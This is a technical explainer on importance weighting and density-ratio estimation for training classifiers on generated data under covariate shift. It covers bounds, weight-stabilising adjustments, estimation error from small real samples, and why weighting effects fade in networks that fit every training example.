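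Cortes and colleagues first treat the case in which no weight exceeds some limit M. Suppose there are K candidate classifiers and m generated examples, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M(log K + log(1/δ))/(3m) + √(2 E_Q[w²] (log K + log(1/δ))/m).

In the two-type example, M is 2.5. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 generated questions and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 5.7 percentage points.

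A limit on the weights is a strong assumption. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) points out that it fails even for two normal distributions with equal variance whose means differ by 0.05. The huge weights in that case belong to inputs that are extremely improbable under both distributions, so the second moment is still finite. The main theorem of Cortes and colleagues requires only a finite second moment and weights above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

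**true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2^(5/4) · √E_Q[w²] · [(p log(2em/p) + log(4/δ))/m]^(3/8)**.

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and p is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many different patterns of loss the family can produce. For a two-class linear classifier with nine features and a constant, p is 10. Since E_Q[w²] is the exponential of the Rényi divergence, the added term grows with the distance between P and Q. As m increases, the term shrinks more slowly than the usual m^(−1/2). According to the *Notes*, the proof gives the usual rate apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent of 3/8 comes from replacing that factor with a simpler expression.

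The theorem shows that weighted training can succeed with unbounded weights if there is enough data, but its numerical guarantee is weak. With p = 10, δ = 0.05 and the two-type weights, the added term is 51 percentage points for 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 8.5 million. In the normal example with ten features, the term exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training may still succeed, because the theorem has to cover the worst case.

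However, Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with E_Q[w²]. It applies when the weights are bounded and the family includes a classifier that is always wrong. With some fixed probability, the weighted loss of at least one classifier is off by at least √((E_Q[w²] − 1)/4m). This is because the always-wrong classifier's weighted loss is the average weight, which varies around 1 from sample to sample.

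The main theorem assumes that the weights are known and the loss is bounded, but the logarithmic loss used in most training is unbounded. The theorem also doesn't compare weighted with unweighted training, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer either. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) later gave two-sided bounds that need only some moment higher than the first to be finite, and *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) gave tighter ones.

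### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Several adjustments make the weights more even. Each reduces the variance but moves the estimate away from the correct one. In the two-type example, where the true error rate is 15%, they have these effects after the weights have been divided by their sum:

| Weights | Short | Long | Estimated error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 9.0% | 10,000 |
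| Relative density ratio, α = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 11.3% | 9,210 |
| Flattened, power 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 11.7% | 9,000 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.625 | 2 | 13.9% | 7,280 |
| Correct | 0.625 | 2.5 | 15.0% | 6,400 |

**Self-normalising** means dividing the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one. This prevents a weighted error rate from exceeding 100%, which can happen with raw weights. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, note that the self-normalised estimate is biased, but that the bias vanishes as the sample grows and the variance is finite if the loss is bounded. In the two-type example, the bias is about 0.001 percentage points with 10,000 examples but 0.3 points with 32, which matters if the training software normalises within small batches.

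When the firm trains on the whole data set, self-normalising changes very little. It divides every weight by the same number, which leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged but changes the strength of any regularisation penalty relative to the loss. A few very large weights can still dominate, as Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) warn in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*.

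**Capping** replaces every weight above a limit with that limit. It helps only if the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds. In the two-type example, capping at 2 adds a bias of 1.1 percentage points, about twice the standard error of the correctly weighted estimate. The cap would reduce the typical error only if the firm had fewer than about 370 generated questions.

Capping is more useful when the weights are very uneven. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a rule by Ionides that caps each weight at √N times the average weight. This keeps the variance finite even when E_Q[w²] is infinite, and the cap rises as the data set grows. For 10,000 examples it is about 100. In the normal example with 20 features, this cap would lower the weights of only about seven examples but raise the effective size from 67 to about 370. It would remove about a tenth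 of the total weight, so it could bias an error rate by up to ten percentage points.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a less abrupt alternative. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the fitted curve. This typically causes less bias than giving them all the same value. The fit also produces a number k that measures how heavy the tail is, and results may be unstable when k exceeds 0.7. In the example with unequal spreads, k is 1 − 1/s². It reaches 0.5 where the variance of the weights becomes infinite, and 0.7 when the real variance is 3.3 times the generated one. The firm should therefore check k as well as the effective sample size.

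Large weights may also be correct and necessary. When Cortes and colleagues capped the true weights in their two-dimensional problem, nothing changed until they capped the largest 1%, and then the results got worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. They sped up learning by sorting the weights into groups of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average, using cross-validation to choose the number of groups.

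**Flattening** raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives equal weights, and a power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged. In the normal example, weights raised to the power 0.5 are, up to a constant factor, the correct weights for a target halfway between the generated and real distributions. With 20 features, this increases the effective size from 67 to about 2,900, but the classifier is then trained for the halfway distribution instead of the real one.

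No single power suits every problem. Wang and colleagues used weights to correct the predicted probabilities of image classifiers on a new kind of image, and the best power differed between models. Letting their method choose the power reduced the average calibration error over nine tasks slightly, from 14.5% to 13.5%.

Grover and colleagues use "clipping" for a different adjustment, which raises small weights to a minimum value but does not limit large ones.

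**The relative density ratio** can use any mixture of the two distributions, not only the equal one described earlier. If P has a share α in the mixture, the ratio is

r_α(x) = p(x) / [αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α].

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) proposed the relative density ratio in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* and showed that it never exceeds 1/α, even where w(x) is unbounded. Small weights change little, and large ones shrink smoothly towards 1/α. Kimura and Hino add that the relative ratio is numerically more stable than flattening, which still requires the ordinary ratio.

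These weights are biased when used on generated data alone, but they are exactly right for a training set in which a share α of the examples is real. If the firm trains on its 300 real and 10,000 generated questions together, α is 2.9%, and giving every question in the pool the weight r_α(x) makes the weighted loss unbiased. No weight exceeds about 34, and the effective sample size cannot fall below 300. The pool also satisfies the support condition, because the real questions represent whatever the generator misses. With an unbalanced domain classifier, the weight is c(x)/α, so a question with a 90% chance of being real gets a weight of 31 instead of 300. However, the firm can't also use those 300 real questions to test the result.

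## How do estimated weights overfit a small real sample?

So far we have assumed that the weights are correct. In practice the firm has to estimate them using its small real sample, which causes an error that generating more data cannot remove. Suppose the firm reserves 100 of its 300 real questions for a final test and estimates the weights from the other 200.

### Two sources of error

In the two-type example, the firm counts the long questions among those 200. The estimated share has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the weight of 2.5 has a standard error of 0.18. The classifier's error rate is 5% plus 0.2 times the share of long questions, so the estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points from uncertainty about the share.

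The generated sample causes a separate error, because it supplies the classifier's error rate on each type. This error shrinks as the firm generates more questions, provided that the weights have a finite second moment. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Generated questions | From the generated sample | From the real sample | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
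| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Even so, 0.7 points is much better than the 2.5 points the firm would get by testing the classifier on the 200 labelled questions alone. The firm needs the real sample only to estimate how many questions are long, and it uses the generated data to estimate how often the classifier fails on each type.

The gain disappears if generated long questions are easier than real ones. If the classifier gets 30% of the real long questions wrong but only 25% of the generated ones, the weighted error estimate is 2.5 points too low, a bias as large as the standard error the firm was trying to avoid.

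### Fifty types instead of two

Now suppose questions come in 50 types, all equally common in both distributions, so that every correct weight is 1. Each type appears four times on average among the 200 real questions, with a standard deviation of about two, so a typical estimated weight is off by about 50%. On average, about one type is missing from the real sample, and its generated questions get a weight of zero.

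These errors largely cancel when the firm evaluates a fixed classifier, because if one type is over-represented in the real sample, others must be under-represented. If the classifier's error rate varies between types with a standard deviation of 10 points, the real sample again contributes a standard error of only 0.7 points.

Errors in the weights do more harm in training. The weighted loss doesn't penalize the classifier for getting a question type wrong if that type is missing from the 200 real questions, and a type that happened to turn up eight times has twice the influence it should. The classifier then fits accidents of the real sample, even though it never trained on those questions directly.

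How much damage this does depends on the learning algorithm. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, call an algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss on any example. If the weights add up to one, the change in the target loss is at most

β × Σ |estimated weight − correct weight|,

where β measures the algorithm's sensitivity. In the two-type example, the sum is about 0.06 on average. With 50 types it is about 0.39, and it stays there however many questions the firm generates.

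For kernel ridge regression and similar methods, the upper limit on β is inversely proportional to the strength of the regularisation penalty. A stronger penalty on the final model therefore limits the harm from bad weights, but it also restricts what the model can learn when the weights are good.

The effective sample size does not reveal this overfitting. In the 50-type example, the estimated weights would give 10,000 generated questions an effective sample size of about 8,000, which seems adequate. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports a related problem in one setting with poor overlap, where the true weights had an effective sample size of only 9.8. A low cap on the estimated weights kept their effective sample size higher by excluding the large weights that the correction needed.

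### Many features

A domain classifier does not need separate types, but it faces the same shortage of real examples. Suppose again that the two distributions are identical, and that the firm fits a logistic regression without a penalty to d independent, standardised features. Every coefficient should be zero. The variance of each estimated coefficient is approximately

1/N_real + 1/N_generated.

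With 200 real and 10,000 generated questions this is 0.0051, and with a million generated questions it is still 0.0050. The logarithm of a weight combines the errors of all d coefficients, so its typical error is about √(d/200). With 20 features, a typical weight is off by a factor of 1.4. With 100 features the factor is 2, and with 400, a plausible size for an embedding, it is about 4. The approximation underestimates the error for that many features.

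*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) calls the smaller of its two samples the "information bottleneck" for this reason. It balances the classes by randomly cutting the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. If the firm kept only 200 generated questions, the variance of each coefficient would roughly double, so it would do better to use them all and correct for the imbalance in the formula.

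### When the classifier separates the samples completely

A domain classifier may separate real from generated examples because it has memorised the 200 real ones, in which case it does much worse on held-out examples. It may also succeed because the real and generated examples differ in some consistent detail, such as punctuation or image noise, and then it does just as well on held-out examples.

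In both cases almost every generated example gets a weight near zero, and rescaling the weights makes the problem worse. Suppose the classifier gives 99% of the 10,000 generated questions a probability of 0.00001 of being real, and the other 1% a probability of 0.001. The raw weights are 0.0005 and 0.05. After the firm divides them by their average, they become about 0.5 and 50. Half the total weight then falls on 100 questions that may have only an unusual apostrophe in common, and the effective sample size is about 390.

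Odunlami and colleagues show that a perfect classifier of this kind exists exactly when the two distributions have disjoint support, meaning that no region of inputs has positive probability under both. The density ratio is then zero for every generated example, so no correct weights exist.

They tested how close image generators come to this case. They had four generators recreate images of big cats and bears from captions of real photographs, so that the content would match. A classifier separated real from generated images almost perfectly within each category. To rule out leakage, they built the classifier on an image model that had not trained on the real photographs. They conclude that the supports are probably mostly separate, even for modern generators.

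The result does not prove disjoint support. If real and generated inputs differ by half a standard deviation in each of 100 independent, normally distributed features, the supports overlap completely, but the best possible classifier labels 99.4% of them correctly. This distinction hardly matters for weighting, because the second moment of the correct weights is about 7 × 10¹⁰ even with this overlap. The experiment covered only images, and generated text may overlap more with real text.

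Across the 90 network architectures that Odunlami and colleagues tested, the error on images from one generator explained 92% of the variation in error on real images. The details that distinguish generated images from real ones therefore seem to have little effect on which models recognise the animals best. That is a reason to estimate weights only from features that matter for the task.

### Real examples that also served as prompts

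Firms often show a language model some real examples and ask for more like them. If they then use the same examples to estimate the weights, the synthetic and real samples are not independent.

Suppose the firm generates 50 rewrites of each of its 200 real questions. Payout questions make up 2% of what customers send, but by chance they make up 4% of the 200. They will also make up about 4% of the rewrites, so their estimated weight will be 1 when it should be 0.5. The two samples will match well in any comparison, because the rewrites reproduce the sampling error of the real data. The 10,000 rewrites also contain no more information about what customers ask than the 200 real questions do.

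Reuse can also distort a domain classifier. If a real question is in the held-out part while its 50 rewrites are in the training part, the classifier learns that questions of this kind are generated and gives the real question too low a probability of being real. Keeping each prompt and its rewrites in the same part prevents this leak but does not restore the missing information about customers.

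A better solution is to use some real questions as prompts and others to estimate the weights. Once the prompts are chosen, the generated questions come from a fixed distribution, and the remaining real questions are an independent sample from the target distribution. In the example, payout questions would make up about 2% of those remaining questions and 4% of the generated ones, so the estimated weight would be about 0.5. However, this leaves fewer real questions for estimating the weights.

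### Regularisation and cross-fitting

A penalty on the domain classifier pulls its coefficients towards zero and therefore the weights towards 1. This shrinks differences between the samples that are only noise, but it also shrinks the real ones. Suppose the samples differ by half a standard deviation in one feature, so the correct coefficient is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. With 100 features, the squared errors of the estimated coefficients add up to about 0.5. If the penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, the best amount of shrinkage keeps 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or a third, of each one. With 10 features, it would keep 83%. Regularisation therefore works much better after the firm has reduced the number of features.

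Cross-fitting addresses a different problem, which is that a flexible classifier can memorise which questions in its training data are generated and give them too low a weight. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) splits the source data, which corresponds to the generated sample here, into two halves. It weights each half using a classifier trained on the other half and the whole target sample. The firm can do the same, because only generated questions need weights, but it still has to hold out some real questions when it chooses the penalty or checks the calibration.

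The average weight can also differ between classifiers from different folds. If it is 0.8 in one fold and 1.2 in another, the second fold has 50% more influence for no good reason. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026) avoids this by rescaling the weights to average 1 within each fold.

Cross-fitting does not make 200 real examples more informative. It also does not remove the effect of a consistent artefact, because a classifier that uses the generator's punctuation to identify synthetic text can do the same on held-out questions.

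### Corrections for neural ratio estimators

Neural networks that estimate the ratio directly can overfit more severely. The least-squares method minimises ½E_Q[ŵ²] − E_P[ŵ], with each average taken over a finite sample. A flexible network can output enormous values at the 200 real inputs and values near zero at the generated ones. The term −E_P[ŵ] then falls without limit while ½E_Q[ŵ²] stays small.

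*Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) calls this "train-loss hacking". The network behaves as if the two samples had no common support, even when they overlap. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) traces the problem to loss functions without a lower bound. Kato and Teshima found that a lower bound is not enough, because the network still tends to output its largest possible value at the real inputs, which is also why capping the output fails.

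Their correction requires an upper limit on the true density ratio. The user picks a constant C smaller than one divided by that limit, so that C · p(x) is less than q(x) for every input the generator can produce. For the least-squares method, the new quantity to minimise is

average over real inputs of [−ŵ + (C/2)ŵ²] + max(0, ½ · average of ŵ² over generated inputs − (C/2) · average of ŵ² over real inputs).

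Without the maximum, the terms with C would cancel and leave the original loss. With unlimited data, the difference inside the maximum cannot be negative. If it is negative in the sample, the network has inflated its output at the real inputs, and replacing the difference with zero stops that inflation from lowering the loss through this term. The remaining term is lowest at ŵ = 1/C, so raising ŵ above 1/C does not lower the loss either.

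In the two-type example the largest weight is 2.5, so C must be below 0.4. In Kato and Teshima's experiments, setting C somewhat too low did little harm, but setting it far too low could hurt performance. They also showed good results in outlier detection, which is a different task from weighting training data. The correction stops the estimate from diverging, but the network still has only 200 real examples to learn the ratio from.

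### Learning from related data sets

Another way to cope with few examples is to learn from other data sets how ratios tend to behave. Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara (2021), in *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, train a neural network on many pairs of related data sets. For each pair:

1. The network summarises a few examples from each data set as a list of numbers.
2. It uses both summaries to compute features for every example.
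3. A least-squares formula fits the relative density ratio to those features.
4. Other examples from the same pair show how accurate the fitted ratio is, and the network adjusts its features to improve it.

For a new pair of data sets, the network keeps its settings and only the least-squares fit changes.

The experiments used images of rotated digits and recordings of spoken letters, with one to five examples from each data set. On the squared-error measure, where lower is better, equal weights (a ratio of 1 everywhere) score −0.5, and no estimator can score below −1. The meta-learned ratio averaged −0.75 on digits and −0.90 on letters, while an ordinary kernel estimator scored −0.58 and −0.68. A neural network trained on the related data sets, with only its last layer adjusted to the new pair, scored about −0.51, hardly better than equal weights.

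The gain may be smaller for the firm. The kernel estimator's width was set by the median-distance rule, which had produced poor weights in the experiments of Kanamori and colleagues. On the task of deciding whether two data sets came from the same distribution, the kernel estimator caught up once each set had five examples. The study did not test sets of 200. The method also needs dozens of related data sets, so the firm would need real and generated questions from many similar businesses or products.

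### Weighting in a learned representation

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of features before they estimate the density ratio. They split the labelled source data, which would be the generated data here, into separate parts. The first part trains a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the label. A domain classifier then estimates the density ratio of these numbers from fresh source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. The last part of the labelled data trains the weighted classifier.

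Compressing the inputs can help even when the original weights are known. Inputs with the same compressed representation get the average of their original weights, which removes variation unrelated to the label. In the earlier example with 20 shifted features, if only one affects the label, using that one alone raises the effective size of 10,000 examples from 67 to 7,800.

Compressing the features also makes the ratio easier to estimate. Jiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra loss that shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size, d is the number of compressed features and β measures how smooth the functions are. The comparable bound for weighting in the original space replaces d with the original number of features. If β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as much data with 20 original features, but eight times as much with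 two compressed features. Both the domain samples and the labelled sample must grow this much, so extra generated data alone would not be enough.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The compressed features must keep everything about the input that helps predict the label, and the density ratio must have positive lower and upper limits, which rules out disjoint support. The real and generated samples must also be independent. A representation learned from generated labels might fail the first condition. For example, if every generated refund question contains the word "refund", the network may keep that word and discard the other clues in real customers' questions.

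Jiao and colleagues compared four versions of the method on six data sets. The table gives accuracy on the target data in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Data set | Compressed features, weights from compressed features | Compressed features, weights from original features | Compressed features, no weights | Original features, weights from original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
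| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weights from the compressed features gave the best result every time, between 1.6 and 11.4 points above training without weights. Weights from the original features helped less, and on the Moon data they made the classifier worse. However, these experiments flattened the weights with a power chosen for each data set, so they do not test the theory directly. None of the six training sets came from a modern generative model.

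When the image networks started from pretrained weights, as most would in practice, ordinary unweighted training beat the new method in three of the four tests. Each test was to recognise objects in one image collection after training on three others. Unweighted training reached 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% in the three tests it won, while the new method reached 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4%. In the fourth, the new method reached 100% and unweighted training 91.5%. A firm with good pretrained embeddings should therefore not expect the gains in the table.

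### How many real inputs the theory asks for

Many earlier guarantees assumed that the density ratio is either bounded or known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* drops both assumptions. It estimates the relative density ratio, caps the estimate slightly below its maximum, and converts it back to the ordinary ratio. This conversion magnifies errors in large weights. With an equal mixture, a relative ratio of 1.90 corresponds to a weight of 19, and one of 1.95 to a weight of 39.

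The theory covers kernel regression and requires the weights to have a finite moment higher than the second. If all their moments are finite, n labelled examples give nearly the best possible rate of learning when the firm also has about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution, where ι ≥ ½ measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. For 10,000 labelled generated examples, this is about a million real inputs if ι = 1 and 100 million if ι = ½. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors.

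With a Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, the guarantee also requires more than 6,000 inputs from each distribution, even for very smooth ratios. Weights estimated from 200 real questions may still work, but the theorem does not cover them.

An archive of unlabelled customer messages would help here too. With 5,000 of them, the real sample's contribution to the standard error in the two-type example would fall from 0.7 to 0.14 percentage points.

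## When does weighting change what a model learns?

Weights change the average loss that training minimises, but they don't always change the resulting model. They matter most when the model has to give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others.

Suppose the correct output is y = x² for every input x between 0 and 1. Generated inputs are spread evenly over this range, with density q(x) = 1, while real inputs have density p(x) = 2x, so large values are more common. The correct weight is therefore w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = 2x. With unlimited data and no noise, the least-squares line has slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x) and passes through the average x and the average y.

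1. Without weights, the averages of x and y are 1/2 and 1/3, and the variance and covariance are both 1/12. The slope is 1 and the line is x − 1/6.
2. With weights, the averages are 2/3 and 1/2, the variance is 1/18 and the covariance is 1/15. The slope is 1.2 and the line is 1.2x − 0.3.

| Model | Mean squared error on generated inputs | Mean squared error on real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line, x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
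| Weighted line, 1.2x − 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| Quadratic, with or without weights | 0 | 0 |

The weighted line is closer to the curve near x = 1, where real inputs are common, and further from it near zero. A quadratic model avoids this trade-off because it can equal x² everywhere, which makes its error zero, so weighting can't improve it.

If the outputs are noisy, weighting makes the quadratic model worse. In large samples, the model's average squared error on real inputs (not counting the noise itself) is 3σ²/n without weights and 3.43σ²/n with them, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of generated examples.

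### Models with a fixed number of parameters

Shimodaira's 2000 paper established the general pattern for models with a fixed number of parameters. As Gogolashvili and colleagues explain, unweighted training converges to the model in the class that is closest to the truth on the training inputs, while weighted training converges to the one closest on the target inputs. These are the same model if the class contains the truth. However, Shimodaira's result applies only to very large samples and compares unweighted training only with weighted versions of the same method.

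Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both limits for well-specified models, meaning those that can represent the true relation. They studied maximum likelihood, which is ordinary training with the negative logarithm of the predicted probability as the loss. They proved that, with enough data, its loss on the target distribution exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

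Tr(I_P I_Q⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where d is the number of parameters. I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices under the real and generated distributions, which measure how much each distribution's data reveal about the parameters. The inverse of I_Q describes how uncertain the parameters are after training on generated data, and I_P describes how much that uncertainty matters on real inputs.

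Ge and colleagues also proved that unweighted training is minimax optimal, which means that no other method can achieve a lower worst-case error, apart from constants and the logarithm. The proof covers only methods that learn from labelled source data, so it doesn't rule out gains from also training on the 300 labelled real questions.

The difference can be very large. In the earlier example with 20 normally distributed features, each shifted by half a standard deviation, correct weights cut the effective size of 10,000 examples to 67. For a well-specified linear regression on those features, the trace in the formula is 25, compared with 20 if there were no shift, so the shift reduces the accuracy of unweighted training about as much as losing a fifth of the data would. The corresponding figure for weighted regression is about 3,300, so in large samples it would need over 130 times as much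 data as unweighted regression for the same accuracy.

The theorem requires a smooth loss with a single minimum and a sample above a certain size. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, that size grows as d⁴, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, this is 160,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. They say this threshold may not be tight. The theorem does not require a limit on the density ratio.

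Their results for misspecified models are weaker. They show that unweighted training can converge to the wrong model however much data it has, and they give an upper bound on the error of weighted training when the density ratio is bounded. But their proof that weighting is optimal covers only certain specially constructed distributions and model classes. For other misspecified models, a compromise between weighted and unweighted training, or a different method, might do better.

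No model is exactly right in practice, so weighting is worthwhile only if the misfit is large enough to justify the extra variance. One solution is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, and to tune that exponent. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* notes that analysts usually choose the exponent with importance-weighted cross-validation or a criterion similar to AIC, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. It argues that relying on a single exponent ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is right, and proposes averaging models instead.

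### Kernel methods and flexible models

A model can have a great many parameters and still be misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied this case with kernel ridge regression, which builds a function f from kernels centred on the training inputs and minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The second term is a penalty that favours smoother functions. They proved that the result converges to the function in the model class closest to the true function, where the weights determine which function is closest. Equal weights give the best approximation on the training inputs, and density-ratio weights give the best one on the target inputs. If the class contains the true function, any reasonable weights lead to it.

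With a Gaussian kernel, the model class can approximate any ordinary function as closely as desired, so the weights do not change what the model learns in the limit of infinite data. Polynomial kernels and models built from a fixed number of random features are more restricted. So are kernels that approximate a neural network of finite width, even when the network has more parameters than there are training examples. For these models, the wrong weights can cause an error that more data will not remove.

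The proof assumes that outputs are bounded, that a closest function exists and is fairly smooth, and that the higher moments of the weights don't grow too fast. The penalty λ must also shrink at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

Gogolashvili and colleagues tested regression with a Gaussian kernel on two curves, with training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. On a smooth curve, unweighted regression did slightly better than weighted regression when each used its best penalty. Weighting helped on a curve that was almost a step, which smooth functions fit poorly. The kernel therefore behaved as well specified for the smooth curve but misspecified for the near-step. A kernel that can approximate any function with unlimited data may still fit poorly with the data available.

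A penalty can also make the choice of examples matter even when the model class contains the truth and every label is correct. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves this with an example in which a penalised linear model is trained on a large source pool. Selecting examples, which is the same as weighting them 0 or 1, moves the remaining error into a direction in which the target data hardly vary. The target loss then approaches zero, while training on the full pool leaves an error that doesn't disappear. Fine-tuning on a fixed number of examples corrects almost none of that error. The example is contrived, because the target distribution has to change as the pool grows, but it shows that having a well-specified model is not enough reason to ignore weights when the penalty is strong.

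### Neural networks that fit every training example

Many neural networks can classify every training example correctly. They don't have to misclassify some examples to get others right, so weighting the examples may have no effect on what they learn.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weighting changes what a model learns, using 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a higher weight on dogs made the networks label more test images as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

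The 17 differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual images, with an average of 82% giving a test image the same label. Among networks with the same importance weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random disagreement. Still, changing the importance weights by a factor of thousands did not visibly affect the labels more than changing the random starting point did.

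Byrd and Lipton then tried several changes to the training:

| Change | Did the weights still matter after long training? |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) | Yes, partly |
| Batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers) in a residual network | Yes, partly |
| The same residual network without batch normalisation | No |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | No |
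| Flipping 5% of the training labels | No |

In the last row, the flipped labels made the true classes overlap, but the effect of weighting still faded because the network could fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

All these experiments weighted examples by class rather than by density ratio. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) explains that covariate shift is harder to test on images because calculating correct weights would require the joint distribution of all the pixels. But the explanation for the fading applies to any bounded weights, so it should hold for density ratios too.

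### Why the effect fades

Consider two training examples, one at x = −1 with a negative label and one at x = +1 with a positive label. The positive example has four times the weight. A classifier computes θx + b and predicts the positive label when the result is above zero. An example's margin is this output multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so it is θ + b for the positive example and θ − b for the negative one. With the exponential loss, which behaves like the usual logistic loss when margins are large, training minimises

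4 · exp(−(θ + b)) + exp(−(θ − b)).

For any given θ, the best b is ½ log 4, or about 0.69, which puts the boundary between the two predictions at x = −0.69/θ. But a larger θ always lowers the loss, so gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps increasing θ. As θ grows, the boundary moves from −0.69 at θ = 1 to −0.069 at θ = 10 and approaches 0, where equal weights would put it.

Multiplying a loss by 4 is the same as reducing the margin by log 4, or 1.39. That matters when margins are around 2 but not when they are around 200. Even a weight of 256 reduces the margin by only 5.5.

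*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved the general result that if a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest possible margin, whatever the weights. Only the training examples nearest that boundary determine its position. The weights affect how quickly training converges, and the paper's bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only halves the bound, which helps to explain why the effect of the weights can take so long to disappear.

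When the model cannot separate the classes, the importance weights continue to affect what it learns however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues split such data into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it can't. On the second part, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum whose position depends on the weights. This is the same trade-off as in the line-fitting example.

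For nonlinear networks, they proved that the margin also stops depending on the importance weights as the penalty on the parameters approaches zero. The proof assumes an activation function such as ReLU and no constant terms.

In theory, a well-specified model does not need weighting, because unweighted training reaches the right answer anyway. The results on separable data show that weights eventually stop affecting training, but the network may still need correction. It may have fitted every generated question and still misclassify new questions of a kind that was rare in the generated data.

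### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping is the simplest solution, because it ends training before the margins grow too large. L2 regularisation also limits margin growth, which explains why it preserved some of the effect of weighting in the experiments, while dropout did not. In the two-point example, a penalty that held θ at 2 would keep the boundary at −0.35.

Byrd and Lipton object that the size of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, neither of which is related to the density ratio. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) adds that, in wide networks, regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Xu and colleagues also warn that restoring the weights' effect does not guarantee better predictions, because regularisation changes the margins too.

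In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute weighting's loss of effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. In the two-point example, training then minimises 4/(θ + b) + 1/(θ − b) when the margins are large. The minimum is at b = θ/3, so the boundary stays at x = −1/3 however large θ becomes.

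They tested this loss on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes and on photographs of faces with a misleading correlation. Models trained with it were up to 9% more accurate than models trained with the usual loss and weights. They also found in theory that, for one problem with unequal classes, the best weights were roughly the cube of the correct ones, so a weight of 4 would become 64. But that result requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of examples. For 10,000 generated questions, that is about a trillion features, so the result isn't a good reason for the firm to cube its weights.

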